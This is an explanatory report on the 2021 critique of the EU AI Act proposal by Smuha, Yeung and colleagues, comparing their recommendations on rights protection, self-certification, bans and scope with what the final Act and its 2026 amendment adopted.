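# The 2021 response by Smuha, Yeung and colleagues to the EU AI Act proposal, and what the final Act adopted

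## What did the 2021 response say, and what was it responding to?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union regulation that sets binding rules for developing, selling and using AI systems in every member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published a draft on 21 April 2021 and invited public comment. Seven legal scholars responded with a long critique, *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (Smuha, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues, 2021). It welcomed the move to binding law but argued that the draft gave too little protection to fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy, and it ended with 41 recommendations. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, later amended the draft and adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

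Fundamental rights are the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as privacy, equality and a fair trial. The Commission had modelled its draft on EU product-safety law, which covers goods such as toys and lifts. Much of the scholars' criticism amounts to the claim that a law designed for unsafe products is poorly suited to protecting rights.

### What the Commission proposed

The Commission chose to regulate AI in all sectors at once, with heavier duties where the risk was greater. Madiega (2021) described the proposal's four risk tiers in *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing for members and staff of the European Parliament.

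| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Harmful subliminal manipulation; social scoring by public authorities; live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions | Ban |
| High risk | AI used in recruitment, policing or border control; AI safety components in medical devices or cars | Sale and use allowed if the system meets detailed requirements |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition | Duty to tell people about the AI |
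| Minimal risk | Spam filters, AI in video games | No new duties, only voluntary codes of conduct |

In its press release, *Europe fit for the digital age*, the Commission placed the vast majority of AI systems in the lowest tier. Most of the detailed rules concerned the high-risk tier. A system could enter that tier as part of a product that EU safety law already covered, or by serving one of the uses in Annex III, a list attached to the proposal. Annex III covered eight areas: biometric identification and categorisation, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Smuha and Morandini, in *Trustworthy AI through regulation?*, give examples including software that rates a person's creditworthiness, evaluates an asylum application or marks an exam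 that decides access to education.

Most of the duties fell on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. The deployer, which the proposal called the "user", is the organisation or person using the system under their own authority, such as an employer or a police force. A job applicant whose CV the software ranks is not a user in this sense and had no defined role in the proposal. A deployer who changed the purpose of a high-risk system became its provider and took on the provider's duties.

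Under the proposal, a company that wanted to sell CV-ranking software to employers would first have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, because recruitment is an Annex III use. These requirements covered risk management, data quality, testing, logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity. If the company followed harmonised standards, which are technical standards that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, its software would be presumed to comply. The company would then check for itself that the software met the requirements, a step called the conformity assessment. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric identification could require an outside assessor, known as a notified body. Finally, the company would affix the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods, enter the system in a public EU database and start selling.

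Public officials would mostly become involved afterwards. In each country, a market surveillance authority could inspect a system, including its source code, and restrict or withdraw it. As Madiega reported, fines could reach €30 million or 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

### Where the proposal came from

The proposal grew out of a project that began with voluntary ethics guidelines. In June 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write them and to recommend policy. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the group had 52 members, about half of them from industry. The Commission was resisting calls for new legislation at the time. Smuha and Yeung, in a later book chapter, *The European Union's AI Act*, attributed this reluctance partly to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR),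 the EU's data protection law. The Commission could hardly present the GDPR as out of date when it had only just taken effect in 2018.

The group published its Ethics Guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a first draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The Guidelines defined trustworthy AI as lawful (complying with all applicable laws), ethical (adhering to ethical principles and values) and robust (reliable both technically and in its social setting). The group worked out the ethical and robust parts in some detail. The European Commission's web page on the document, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), lists seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, non-discrimination and accountability. The Guidelines offered almost nothing on the lawful part and deliberately left open whether the EU needed new law.

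The group went further in its policy recommendations of June 2019, calling lawfulness "equally crucial" and asking for new legal safeguards graded by risk. A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the Commission, promised legislation on AI. A White Paper followed in February 2020 with only two categories, high-risk and everything else, and no bans. The proposal of April 2021 introduced the four tiers and the bans.

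Karen Yeung and Nathalie Smuha, the response's lead authors, had both worked with the expert group, Yeung as a member and Smuha as its coordinator for the Commission until July 2019. They knew first-hand what the Guidelines had left out. They had also helped to shape the concept they used to judge the Commission's draft, so their reading of what "lawful" should mean was hardly neutral.

### The response

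Smuha and colleagues submitted their 64-page response on 5 August 2021. They wrote on behalf of the LEADS Lab, a research group on law, ethics and accountability in digital society that Yeung heads at the University of Birmingham. Smuha was a researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium and a visitor at the lab. The other five authors were Emma Ahmed-Rengers, Adam Harkens, Wenlong Li, James MacLaren and Riccardo Piselli, all doctoral or postdoctoral researchers at Birmingham.

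They criticised the proposal but also praised a good deal of it. They supported binding obligations with public enforcement because they thought voluntary self-regulation had not offered enough protection. They thought the four tiers improved on the White Paper, and they welcomed the bans as an admission that some uses of AI are by definition incompatible with fundamental rights. They also liked the public database, mandatory logging, the rule that a deployer who repurposes a system becomes a provider, and the recognition that a system may perform differently in the laboratory and in real use.

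Smuha, Yeung and colleagues stated explicitly that their response was not a doctrinal analysis, which would test the draft against the internal requirements of EU law. They conceded that the proposal's legal basis might not permit every change they wanted, and asked the Commission to make such changes "in another legal instrument" if necessary. So where the final Act omits a recommendation, the legislators may have disagreed with it, or they may have thought that it could not be included in this particular regulation.

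### Legally trustworthy AI

The response centres on what it means for trustworthy AI to be lawful, a question the Guidelines had left open. Smuha and colleagues argued that complying with existing rules is not enough, since those rules may be bad or may not cover the system at all. The Commission had itself conceded this by proposing a new regulation. Unlike ethics codes, law has officials who can investigate, independent courts, and remedies that bind the losing party. These give trustworthiness what Smuha and colleagues call "teeth", but they do not guarantee that a law protects the right things.

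They therefore proposed a more demanding standard, legally trustworthy AI, with three pillars. Each pillar gives the law a job to do.

- **Fundamental rights.** The law must assign responsibility for the harms and wrongs of AI to the right people. The authors' example is Clearview AI, an American company that had collected three billion facial images from social media and other websites and whose database European police forces had used. People in such a database may not know that they are in it, so the law cannot simply wait for them to object.
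- **The rule of law.** Someone must enforce the rules, and victims must be able to seek a remedy before an independent court. The rules must also be clear and fit with other law, such as the GDPR, so that people can tell in advance what they may do.
- **Democracy.** The public must have a say in the rules, both when legislators write them and afterwards. People also need enough information about AI systems to understand and contest decisions that significantly affect them.

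The standard requires the legal framework to promote these three values and the AI system itself not to damage them. The second requirement depends on the first, because an adequate framework would not let a harmful system into use without proper precautions. A company could therefore obey every applicable rule and still fail to produce legally trustworthy AI if the rules were too weak.

No court applies this standard, and the Commission never committed to meeting it. Saying that the proposal fell short of it is a political and moral criticism, which leaves open whether the proposal was lawful. However, Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union names all three values among those on which the Union rests, and the expert group had invoked them in 2019.

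### The test for interfering with a right

The first pillar contains the most precise argument in the response. Smuha and colleagues objected that the Commission had treated rights as interests, to be weighed against innovation and the cost of doing business. In rights law a right starts with a strong presumption in its favour, and anyone who wants to override it has to pass a test with three parts:

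1. The interference must serve one of a narrow range of legitimate aims, a law must prescribe it, and it must be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. In other words, the aim must require it, and it must go no further than the aim justifies.
2. The burden of showing all this lies on whoever wants to interfere.
3. A court, or another independent body with similar powers, decides whether they have shown it.

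A few rights, such as freedom from torture and slavery, allow no interference at all.

A police force that wanted to scan the faces of everyone in a railway station to find a missing child would need a law that permits the scan. It would also have to show that less intrusive methods would not work, and that the search justifies checking thousands of unconnected passengers. A judge, not the police, would then decide. Smuha, Yeung and colleagues found no such sequence in the proposal, which left providers to make most judgements about risk through their own risk management.

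The test has a firm basis in EU law, since Article 52 of the Charter already permits limits on rights only if a law provides for them and they are necessary and proportionate. It is less clear when in an AI system's life anyone could apply the test. A company that sells facial recognition software does not know at which station a police force will use it, or for what purpose, and proportionality depends on those facts. The test therefore fits a deployer's decision to use a system better than a provider's decision to sell one, yet the proposal put most of its duties on providers.

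### From the proposal to the final Act

The Council and the Parliament each worked out a position before negotiating with the other. According to *Artificial intelligence act*, the European Parliament's online account of the procedure, the Council settled its position in December 2022, with a narrower definition of AI and an explicit exclusion for national security. The Parliament followed in June 2023 with more bans and, in certain cases, a duty to assess the impact of a high-risk system on fundamental rights. Smuha and Yeung add that the Parliament wanted remedies for people subjected to AI systems but kept a Council idea they disliked, which let providers judge for themselves whether a listed system was really high-risk. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 December 2023. The Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the Council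 endorsed it in May. The Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024 and entered into force on 1 August.

The legislators have since amended the Act. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in June 2026. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the service updated in October 2026. The rules for high-risk systems, which drew much of the scholars' criticism, therefore do not yet apply.

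### Other critics, and the question of influence

Other critics also responded to the proposal in 2021, and some made the same points before Smuha and colleagues did. In June the two EU data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, issued a joint opinion that, as Madiega reported, called for a general ban on the automated recognition of human features in public places. In July the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that providers could declare their own high-risk systems compliant, and that the draft contained no route for complaints or judicial redress. A group from the Robotics and AI Law Society, led by Martin Ebers, also criticised the weak enforcement and the power of private standards bodies. Ebers's group thought the definition of AI was too broad, whereas Smuha and colleagues wanted the rules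 to cover every computational system in the high-risk areas, whether or not it counted as AI.

Madiega's briefing is the clearest sign that the response reached the legislature. It dates from November 2021, before the Parliament's committee had published its draft report, so members could still have acted on it. Madiega named the response as one of two works to read for in-depth analysis and passed on several of its recommendations, including a procedure for adding to the list of bans, independent checks on some high-risk systems before use, an explicit right of redress, and public consultation on changes to Annex III.

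No known amendment or committee report credits the response, and because several groups had asked for the same things, an overlap in content is weak evidence of its influence. The Parliament did add references to democracy and the rule of law, two of the three pillars, but it could have taken them from the Treaty or from the 2019 Guidelines. Smuha and Yeung dismissed those additions as "little more than rhetorical flourishes". Of an earlier case, they wrote that "we will never know" whether the expert group's 2019 recommendations prompted von der Leyen's promise of legislation.

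## Can companies decide for themselves whether their AI systems respect rights?

Most companies could decide this for themselves under the Commission's proposal, and most still can under the final Act. A company that sells a high-risk system decides how much risk to people's rights is acceptable and then, in most cases, certifies its own product. Smuha and colleagues saw this as a basic flaw in the proposal and blamed the choice to protect rights the way EU law protects consumers from unsafe goods.

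### Acceptable risk

Product-safety law works by reducing hazards. A lift manufacturer lists what could go wrong, adds brakes and sensors, and then assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains. No lift is perfectly safe, so the manufacturer has to accept some residual risk. Article 9 of the proposal applied the same method to AI, requiring the provider to take measures until the residual risk "is judged acceptable". The article did not specify who should judge this, so the decision fell to the provider, who also wanted to sell the system.

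The method suits lifts because a lift that works properly injures nobody. An AI system can interfere with a right because it works properly. For example, accurate facial recognition intrudes on privacy more than inaccurate facial recognition does. Under rights law, a court or a similar independent body decides whether the intrusion is justified, and this is not an engineering question. Smuha and colleagues doubted that the average provider had the expertise to foresee all the ways a system might affect rights. They also pointed out that providers have a commercial reason to give economic concerns more weight.

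Other articles gave providers similar discretion. Data sets needed "appropriate" statistical properties and tests had to be "suitable" for the system's purpose, but the provider decided what both words meant. Deployers had few duties beyond following the instructions and keeping logs. The scholars argued that providers should at least have to consult the people affected about which risks were acceptable. The GDPR already requires an organisation that assesses the impact of its data processing to seek, where appropriate, the views of the people whose data it uses.

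### A tool for scoring teenagers

Smuha and colleagues illustrated the problem with an imaginary tool that predicts which teenagers are likely to reoffend. Under the proposal, the tool would have reached the market in four steps.

1. **Intended purpose.** The company states that the tool identifies teenagers who need extra therapeutic support. This statement matters a great deal, because the company measures all later risks against it.
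2. **Risk management.** The company lists the foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse. It might reduce the error rate and warn buyers not to use the scores for anything else. It then decides that the remaining risk is acceptable.
3. **Self-assessment.** The company checks its own documents against the Act's requirements. The tool does not identify anyone biometrically, so no outside body has to look at it.
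4. **Market.** The company affixes the CE mark, registers the tool and sells it to a public authority.

In the scholars' example, the scores then begin to influence which teenagers receive public benefits or a place at a school or training college, although they have never been convicted of a crime. This affects the rights of the child, privacy and the presumption of innocence. Nobody in the four steps has to say whether this is misuse or a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim. Neither the company nor the authority ever has to show an independent body that the scoring is necessary, for example because an interview with a social worker would not work as well.

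The proposal partly addressed this problem. An authority that changed the tool's purpose would itself become the provider, but it would then assess its own use of the tool, so an interested party would still make the decision. Public bodies that supervise fundamental rights could ask for the documents afterwards, and could have the system tested only if the documents were not enough to show whether a breach had occurred.

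The teenagers in the example could still have some protection. The Charter binds public authorities when they apply EU law, and a court could still review a refused school place under national law. Protection is weaker when a private company deploys the system, because the Charter is addressed mainly to the EU institutions and the member states.

The final Act changed Article 9 but still leaves providers to decide whether their systems respect rights. Providers must now consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18. But the article now covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by providing technical information, so a risk inherent in scoring teenagers at all may fall outside it. The Act also bans crime predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits.

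### Two warnings from practice

Smuha and colleagues cited the breast implants made by the French company PIP to show that a CE mark can mislead. By their account, the company sold more than 400,000 implants worldwide that contained cheap industrial-grade silicone, in violation of the CE mark, and the fraud went undetected for a long time. They reasoned that if a scheme with outside assessors could fail so badly, self-certification deserved even less trust. The case also counts against their own remedy of outside assessment, since a dishonest manufacturer got past the assessors. The effectiveness of outside assessment depends on assessors having the power and willingness to look beyond the paperwork.

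Their other case is VioGén, which Spain uses to estimate a woman's risk of further domestic violence. Citing the research organisation AlgorithmWatch, they reported that fourteen of fifteen women killed in 2014 had previously reported their attacker, yet VioGén had classed them as being at low or non-specific risk. The scholars took this as evidence that officials rely too heavily on such scores. The figure alone cannot establish that, because it does not show how many women with low scores came to no harm, or whether officers would have judged the cases better unaided. It does show that a low score can be dangerous, which is easy to miss when a risk assessment concentrates on people wrongly classed as high-risk.

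### What the final Act adopted

Eleven of the 41 recommendations concern these problems. The legislators adopted none of them in full.

| Recommendation | Final Act | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Write necessity, proportionality and independent oversight into the binding text | Articles 5 and 26 do so for some police uses of remote biometric identification; there is no general test | Adopted in part |
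| Oblige private companies directly to respect fundamental rights | Companies have specific duties but no general one | Not adopted |
| Give affected people a say on residual risk | Only the non-binding recitals mention involving stakeholders | Not adopted |
| Consider independent checks beyond biometric systems | Article 43 keeps self-assessment for all other Annex III uses | Not adopted |
| Expand the list of systems needing independent checks, especially in policing and migration, for biometric categorisation and for unscientific methods | Article 43 now covers biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, but providers can avoid the check by applying standards in full | Adopted in part |
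| Make providers justify interferences with rights | Article 27 makes some deployers assess the impact on rights | Adopted in part |
| Limit states' power to skip the conformity assessment, above all for their own systems | Article 46 lets police start using a system before they have permission in urgent cases | Reversed |
| Require information on where data came from and whether it was properly obtained | Article 10 covers the origin of data but does not expressly exclude data collected in breach of rights | Adopted in part |
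| Require organisational oversight: training, logs, and procedures for review and redress | Articles 14 and 26 require trained overseers and at least six months of logs, but no review procedure | Adopted in part |
| Clarify the links to police data-protection law | Articles 26 and 27 connect the impact assessments; the position of private providers remains unclear | Adopted in part |
| Involve public-interest groups in setting standards | Articles 40 and 67 call for balanced representation and create an advisory forum, without guaranteeing a vote | Adopted in part |

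The rules on independent checks changed least between the proposal and the final Act. A provider of software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or assesses asylum claims still certifies its own compliance. Even a provider of biometric systems may do so if it has applied harmonised standards in full. The Commission can extend outside assessment to other Annex III uses without new legislation, but it must first consider whether there are enough qualified assessors.

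Article 46 lets a national authority allow a system into use in an emergency before its conformity assessment is complete. Smuha and colleagues feared that states would use this power to favour their own systems. The final text makes a small improvement by requiring a duly justified request, but it also lets police and civil protection authorities use a system first and ask for permission during or after the use. If permission is refused, they must stop using it at once and discard the results. This safeguard comes too late for anyone the police have already stopped or searched.

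The scholars were concerned about both the quality of data and what providers assume it measures. For example, a police force might train a system on arrests as a stand-in for crimes, although many people who are arrested are never charged and many crimes lead to no arrest. The proposal required providers to state such assumptions but not to show that they were reasonable, and the final Act is no stricter on this point. The proposal also required data sets to be complete and free of errors, which the scholars called potentially unrealistic. The final Act requires this only as far as possible.

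The scholars were also sceptical of human oversight. People use these systems to find patterns that they could not find themselves, so the person supervising one often cannot tell whether its output is right. The proposal required two people to confirm a biometric identification before anyone acted on it. Smuha and colleagues objected that this could mean two people looking at the same screen. The final Article 14 requires the two to verify the match separately. However, EU or national law may waive that requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained.

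### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The legislators' main addition was Article 27, which requires certain deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It applies to Annex III systems except those for critical infrastructure. A bank must therefore carry out an assessment before using AI to score borrowers, but a private employer that provides no public services can use AI to rank job applicants without one.

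The deployer has to describe:

- the process in which it will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how human oversight will work
- what it will do if the risks materialise, including its arrangements for complaints

The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results of its assessment. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or one the provider has made.

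It is sensible to place the duty on the deployer, which knows where and why it will use the system when the provider often does not. Under Article 27, an authority that bought the teenage scoring tool would have to name teenagers as the affected group, list exclusion from school as a risk and explain how they could complain. It would not have to show that the scoring was necessary, or that the benefit justified the loss of a school place. Nor does the market surveillance authority have to approve the assessment before use begins. Smuha and colleagues had asked for a plain-language argument about necessity and proportionality that an independent body could review, so the Act adopted that recommendation at most in part.

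Other laws fill some of the gap. Where the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment, the assessment must address whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. The Law Enforcement Directive, which governs how police use personal data, also requires an impact assessment, but its list of minimum contents covers risks and safeguards, not necessity. The written justification is therefore most likely to be missing in policing, where interference with rights can be most severe.

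In their 2025 chapter, Smuha and Yeung concluded that the Act leaves much of the regulating to providers, with too little supervision and too few ways for people to obtain a remedy. The provisions on conformity assessment support this conclusion, but it applies less well to deployers, because Articles 26 and 27 gave them duties that were not in the proposal.

### Could the EU have done more?

In the legislators' defence, they may have lacked the power to write a general code on AI and fundamental rights, as Smuha and colleagues partly conceded. The Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the internal market, and partly on Article 16, which concerns personal data. Smuha and colleagues called this combination "an uneasy marriage". The Charter gives the EU no new powers, so a general code might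 have needed a different legal basis.

Article 114 limits the Act less than this defence suggests. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on the basis of Article 114 alone. Among other changes, it bans AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. In the recitals, the legislators explain why the ban is a proportionate interference with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They thus used market law to protect rights, and they applied the same reasoning that the scholars wanted from providers. Still, banning a product from the market is a familiar use of Article 114, while making a police force justify each use of a system has much less to do with trade.

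There is also a case for the product-safety approach. Courts usually hear a case after someone has suffered harm, whereas a duty to look for bias can prevent discrimination before a system reaches its first user. Such a duty also protects people who would never go to court. Product rules can also require companies to give reasons. For example, providers that process sensitive data, such as data on ethnicity, to correct bias must record why this was strictly necessary and why other data would not do. The drafters could have written a similar rule for cases where the AI system itself interferes with rights. The scholars did not want to abolish the technical requirements, so their argument supports adding a rights test to the product rules.

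The expense and delay of outside assessment are a harder problem. Assessors are scarce, and small companies feel the expense most. Raposo (2026) argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act already requires too much of high-risk systems. The PIP case also suggests that an expensive check may achieve little. These points weigh against outside assessment for every system in Annex III, which Smuha and colleagues did not ask for. They gave priority to areas such as policing and migration, where their case is strongest because people cannot refuse to deal with the deployer or choose a competitor.

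### Late standards and new dates

Much now depends on harmonised standards, which could turn a vague word such as "acceptable" into something a company can check. Smuha and colleagues warned that consumer and civil society groups often lack the money and technical knowledge to help write them. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management by providers of AI systems, in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

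The delay could temporarily make independent checks more common than the legislators intended. Providers of biometric systems can avoid an outside assessment only by applying standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If neither exists when the rules take effect, these providers will have to use an outside assessor until the standards arrive.

The late standards were one reason for the Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. The European Union also cited delays in setting up national authorities and said compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The Omnibus delayed the rules for Annex III systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year. The Annex III delay also applies to Article 27, so no deployer yet has to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment it requires.

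Raposo considered the changes more cosmetic than real and thought that Brussels had mainly bought itself time. It is true that Article 9 and self-assessment for most Annex III uses survived intact. Several of the surrounding duties did change:

- **Impact assessments.** Deployers may refer to their data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, instead of repeating the work.
- **Sensitive data.** Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, may now also use such data to correct bias, under the same strict conditions.
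- **Training.** Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. The separate duty to give human oversight to trained people remains.
- **Paperwork.** More companies may use simplified technical documentation, including some that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise.
- **Rights bodies.** Equality bodies and similar authorities must request documents under the Act through the market surveillance authority, which has to obtain them from the company if necessary.

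The treatment of older systems may matter more than any of these. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it may keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment, as long as it does not significantly change the design. CV-ranking software that reaches the market in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, such as the teenage scoring tool, must comply by 2 August 2030.

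## Which uses of AI did the authors want banned or regulated, and what did the Act do?

A company has to meet the high-risk requirements only if the Act covers its software and classes it as high-risk. Smuha and colleagues wanted a wider scope, more bans, and a high-risk list that the Commission could extend as the technology changed. The legislators came closest to these demands on bans, raising the number from four in the proposal to eight in 2024 and adding two more in 2026. On scope and the high-risk list, they mostly kept the proposal's approach or moved further from what Smuha and colleagues wanted.

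The response contains 18 recommendations on these subjects. The legislators adopted three, adopted seven in part, left out five and did the opposite on three. In the table, biometric categorisation means using bodily features to sort people into categories such as sex or ethnicity. Emotion recognition means inferring people's feelings from their faces, voices or other bodily data.

| Recommendation | Final Act | Verdict |
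|---|---|---|
| Cover all software used in high-risk areas, whether or not it counts as AI | Article 3 covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs | Reversed |
| Clarify the position of research, with equal protection in universities and companies, and cover trials in public | Article 2 exempts research but not real-world testing, which Article 60 regulates | Adopted in part |
| Remove a contradiction on military AI and regulate it as far as EU powers allow | Article 2 removes the contradiction by excluding all exclusively military AI | Adopted in part |
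| Treat national security and intelligence uses as high-risk | Article 2 excludes them | Reversed |
| Let the Commission add bans after review and consultation, using set criteria | Article 112 requires a yearly review, but only legislation can add a ban | Adopted in part |
| Extend the manipulation bans to any harm, interference with rights, and harm to groups or EU values | Article 5 now refers to "significant harm" and partly covers groups | Adopted in part |
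| Ban harmful manipulation that is not subliminal | Article 5 adds "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Adopted |
| Protect every group listed in Article 21 of the Charter | Article 5 adds people in "a specific social or economic situation" | Adopted in part |
| Extend the social scoring ban to private companies | Article 5 no longer limits the ban to public authorities | Adopted |
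| Mention proxies for personal characteristics in that ban | Article 5 adds "inferred" characteristics but does not mention proxies | Adopted in part |
| Extend the ban on live facial recognition to other public bodies, and restrict private use more | The ban still covers only law enforcement | Not adopted |
| Consider the surveillance infrastructure that the exceptions permit | Article 5 restricts individual searches, not the building of camera networks | Not adopted |
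| Ban police use of emotion recognition and of live biometric categorisation in public | Article 5 bans some categorisation by sensitive traits, but no police use of emotion recognition | Adopted in part |
| Class other uses of both technologies as high-risk | Annex III lists emotion recognition and categorisation by sensitive or protected traits | Adopted |
| List location-based crime prediction as high-risk | Annex III covers only police systems that concern people | Not adopted |
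| Add general risk criteria to the high-risk list | Article 6(3) uses such criteria to exempt listed systems | Reversed |
| Let the Commission add new areas to Annex III | Article 7 confines additions to the eight existing areas | Not adopted |
| Require disclosure of harmless subliminal techniques | Article 50 contains no such duty | Not adopted |

### What counts as AI, and who is exempt

The proposal defined AI by a list of techniques that included machine learning, logic-based methods and statistics. Smuha and colleagues thought this covered virtually every algorithm, but that a company selling simple automation might never realise an "AI" law applied to it. They considered limiting the law to machine learning but preferred to cover all software in the high-risk areas. They argued that if police use software to detect deepfakes, the risk to a suspect is the same whether the software relies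 on deep learning or cryptography.

The final definition covers only a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, exclude software that only follows rules written by people. A benefits calculator in which officials wrote every rule therefore falls outside the Act, even though a bad rule, like a bad prediction, can leave a family without income. The narrower definition avoids imposing training-data duties on software that has no training data. Smuha, Yeung and colleagues conceded that some requirements would need rewriting for such software.

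The proposal was unclear about research. The final Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, whether in universities or companies, and testing before a product reaches the market. The exemption does not cover trials in real-world conditions. A provider generally needs an approved plan and the participants' informed consent to test an Annex III system on the public. Police trials can go ahead without consent if asking for it would prevent the test, provided the trial has no negative effect on the people involved.

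The proposal contradicted itself on military AI. One article excluded all exclusively military systems, but a recital excluded them only where they fell under the common foreign and security policy. This left unclear whether the law would cover military AI paid for by the European Defence Fund, which is based on the EU's industrial and research powers rather than that policy. Smuha and colleagues also called it an unacceptable gap that the law would not cover autonomous weapons, which the expert group had named as a critical concern in 2019.

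The legislators excluded systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from the Act, whoever uses them. They reasoned that the EU Treaty leaves national security to the member states and that international law is the better framework for warfare. These reasons are weaker for projects that the EU finances.

The proposal did not mention intelligence agencies, but the final Act expressly exempts them. The scholars had imagined an agency that scans social media for extremist posts and passes a watchlist to the police. The Act would apply if the police ran the scanning system themselves for law enforcement, but arguably not if they only receive the names, because they are then not using the system.

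### Manipulation and social scoring

The proposal banned "subliminal" techniques that cause physical or psychological harm. Subliminal stimuli are too faint or brief to notice, but Smuha and colleagues pointed out that a chatbot can trick people into revealing their passwords with sentences they can easily read. The Act's final wording covers such a chatbot, and the recitals confirm that harm also includes damage to financial interests. But the harm must now be "significant", which the proposal did not require, and interference with a right is not enough by itself.

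A separate ban protects vulnerable people from exploitation. The proposal mentioned only age and disability, which the scholars found puzzling, since EU equality law also protects characteristics such as race, sex and religion. The final Act added a person's "social or economic situation", which covers people in extreme poverty and, according to the recitals, ethnic and religious minorities. The ban still doesn't cover sex or sexual orientation.

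Smuha and colleagues also wanted the Act to permit harmless subliminal techniques that a person knowingly chooses, for example to stay motivated, if the provider disclosed them. The final Act allows harmless techniques because its ban requires significant harm, but it does not specifically require providers to disclose them.

The legislators removed the words limiting the social scoring ban to public authorities and those acting "on their behalf", so it now also applies to lenders and landlords. A score is unlawful only if it leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, so ordinary credit scoring based on relevant data remains possible.

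The scholars feared that companies would avoid the ban by scoring postcodes instead of personal traits. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), a trait that a system works out from other data is an inferred characteristic, so a company that guesses someone's income from a postcode would be using an inferred characteristic. It is less certain that a company scoring the postcode directly would be. The guidelines are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, and enforcement has so far done little to clarify the wording. No authority had announced any action under the bans a year after they took effect in February 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

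### Live facial recognition

Both the proposal and the final Act ban police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing attacks and locating suspects. Smuha and colleagues wrote that the proposal's exceptions were so broad that the rule "barely deserves to be called a 'prohibition'". They accepted that police use could sometimes be justified. They objected most to the exception for suspects, which covered a long list of offences carrying a maximum sentence of at least three years.

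The legislators cut that list from 32 offences to 16 and raised the sentence threshold to four years. Police may search only for specific individuals, and they must first assess the impact on fundamental rights. The proposal already required permission from a court or independent authority, except in urgent cases. In those cases, police must now request permission within 24 hours and delete the results if they do not get it.

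These changes restrict searches, but the scholars were equally worried about the cameras and software that make searches possible. People who know that a city can identify them at any moment may stay away from a demonstration even if the system is switched off. Article 5 does not prevent a city from building such a network for the permitted uses. Police may also run facial recognition on recorded footage, which the Act classifies as high-risk but does not ban. The Act does ban building facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV, the practice that made Clearview AI notorious.

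The Act still classifies live facial recognition outside law enforcement as high-risk. Smuha and colleagues argued that a shopping centre or stadium using it could create the same feeling of constant surveillance as police use, and might share its data with the police. The GDPR restricts such uses but does not ban them outright.

### Emotion recognition

The scholars wanted to ban police and other authorities with coercive powers from using emotion recognition, and to class it as high-risk elsewhere. They called the technique pseudoscience and argued that a method that does not work can never be necessary or proportionate. The final Act instead bans it in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons, and classes other uses as high-risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, a call centre may use voice analysis to track its customers' emotions but not its employees'.

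Under the Act, an employer may not use AI to read a job applicant's feelings in a video interview, but a police officer may use it on a suspect if national law allows and the system meets the high-risk requirements. The police might not have to tell the suspect, because the duty to inform people has an exception for criminal investigations. The recitals justify the workplace ban by the technology's poor reliability and the imbalance of power between employer and employee, and both concerns apply at least as strongly when the technology is used in a police station or at a border.

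In 2025, some organisations and individuals asked the European Commission to ban emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration. In its *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission saw no immediate need for a ban, citing a lack of evidence that classifying these systems as high-risk protects people too little, though such evidence can hardly exist before the high-risk rules apply.

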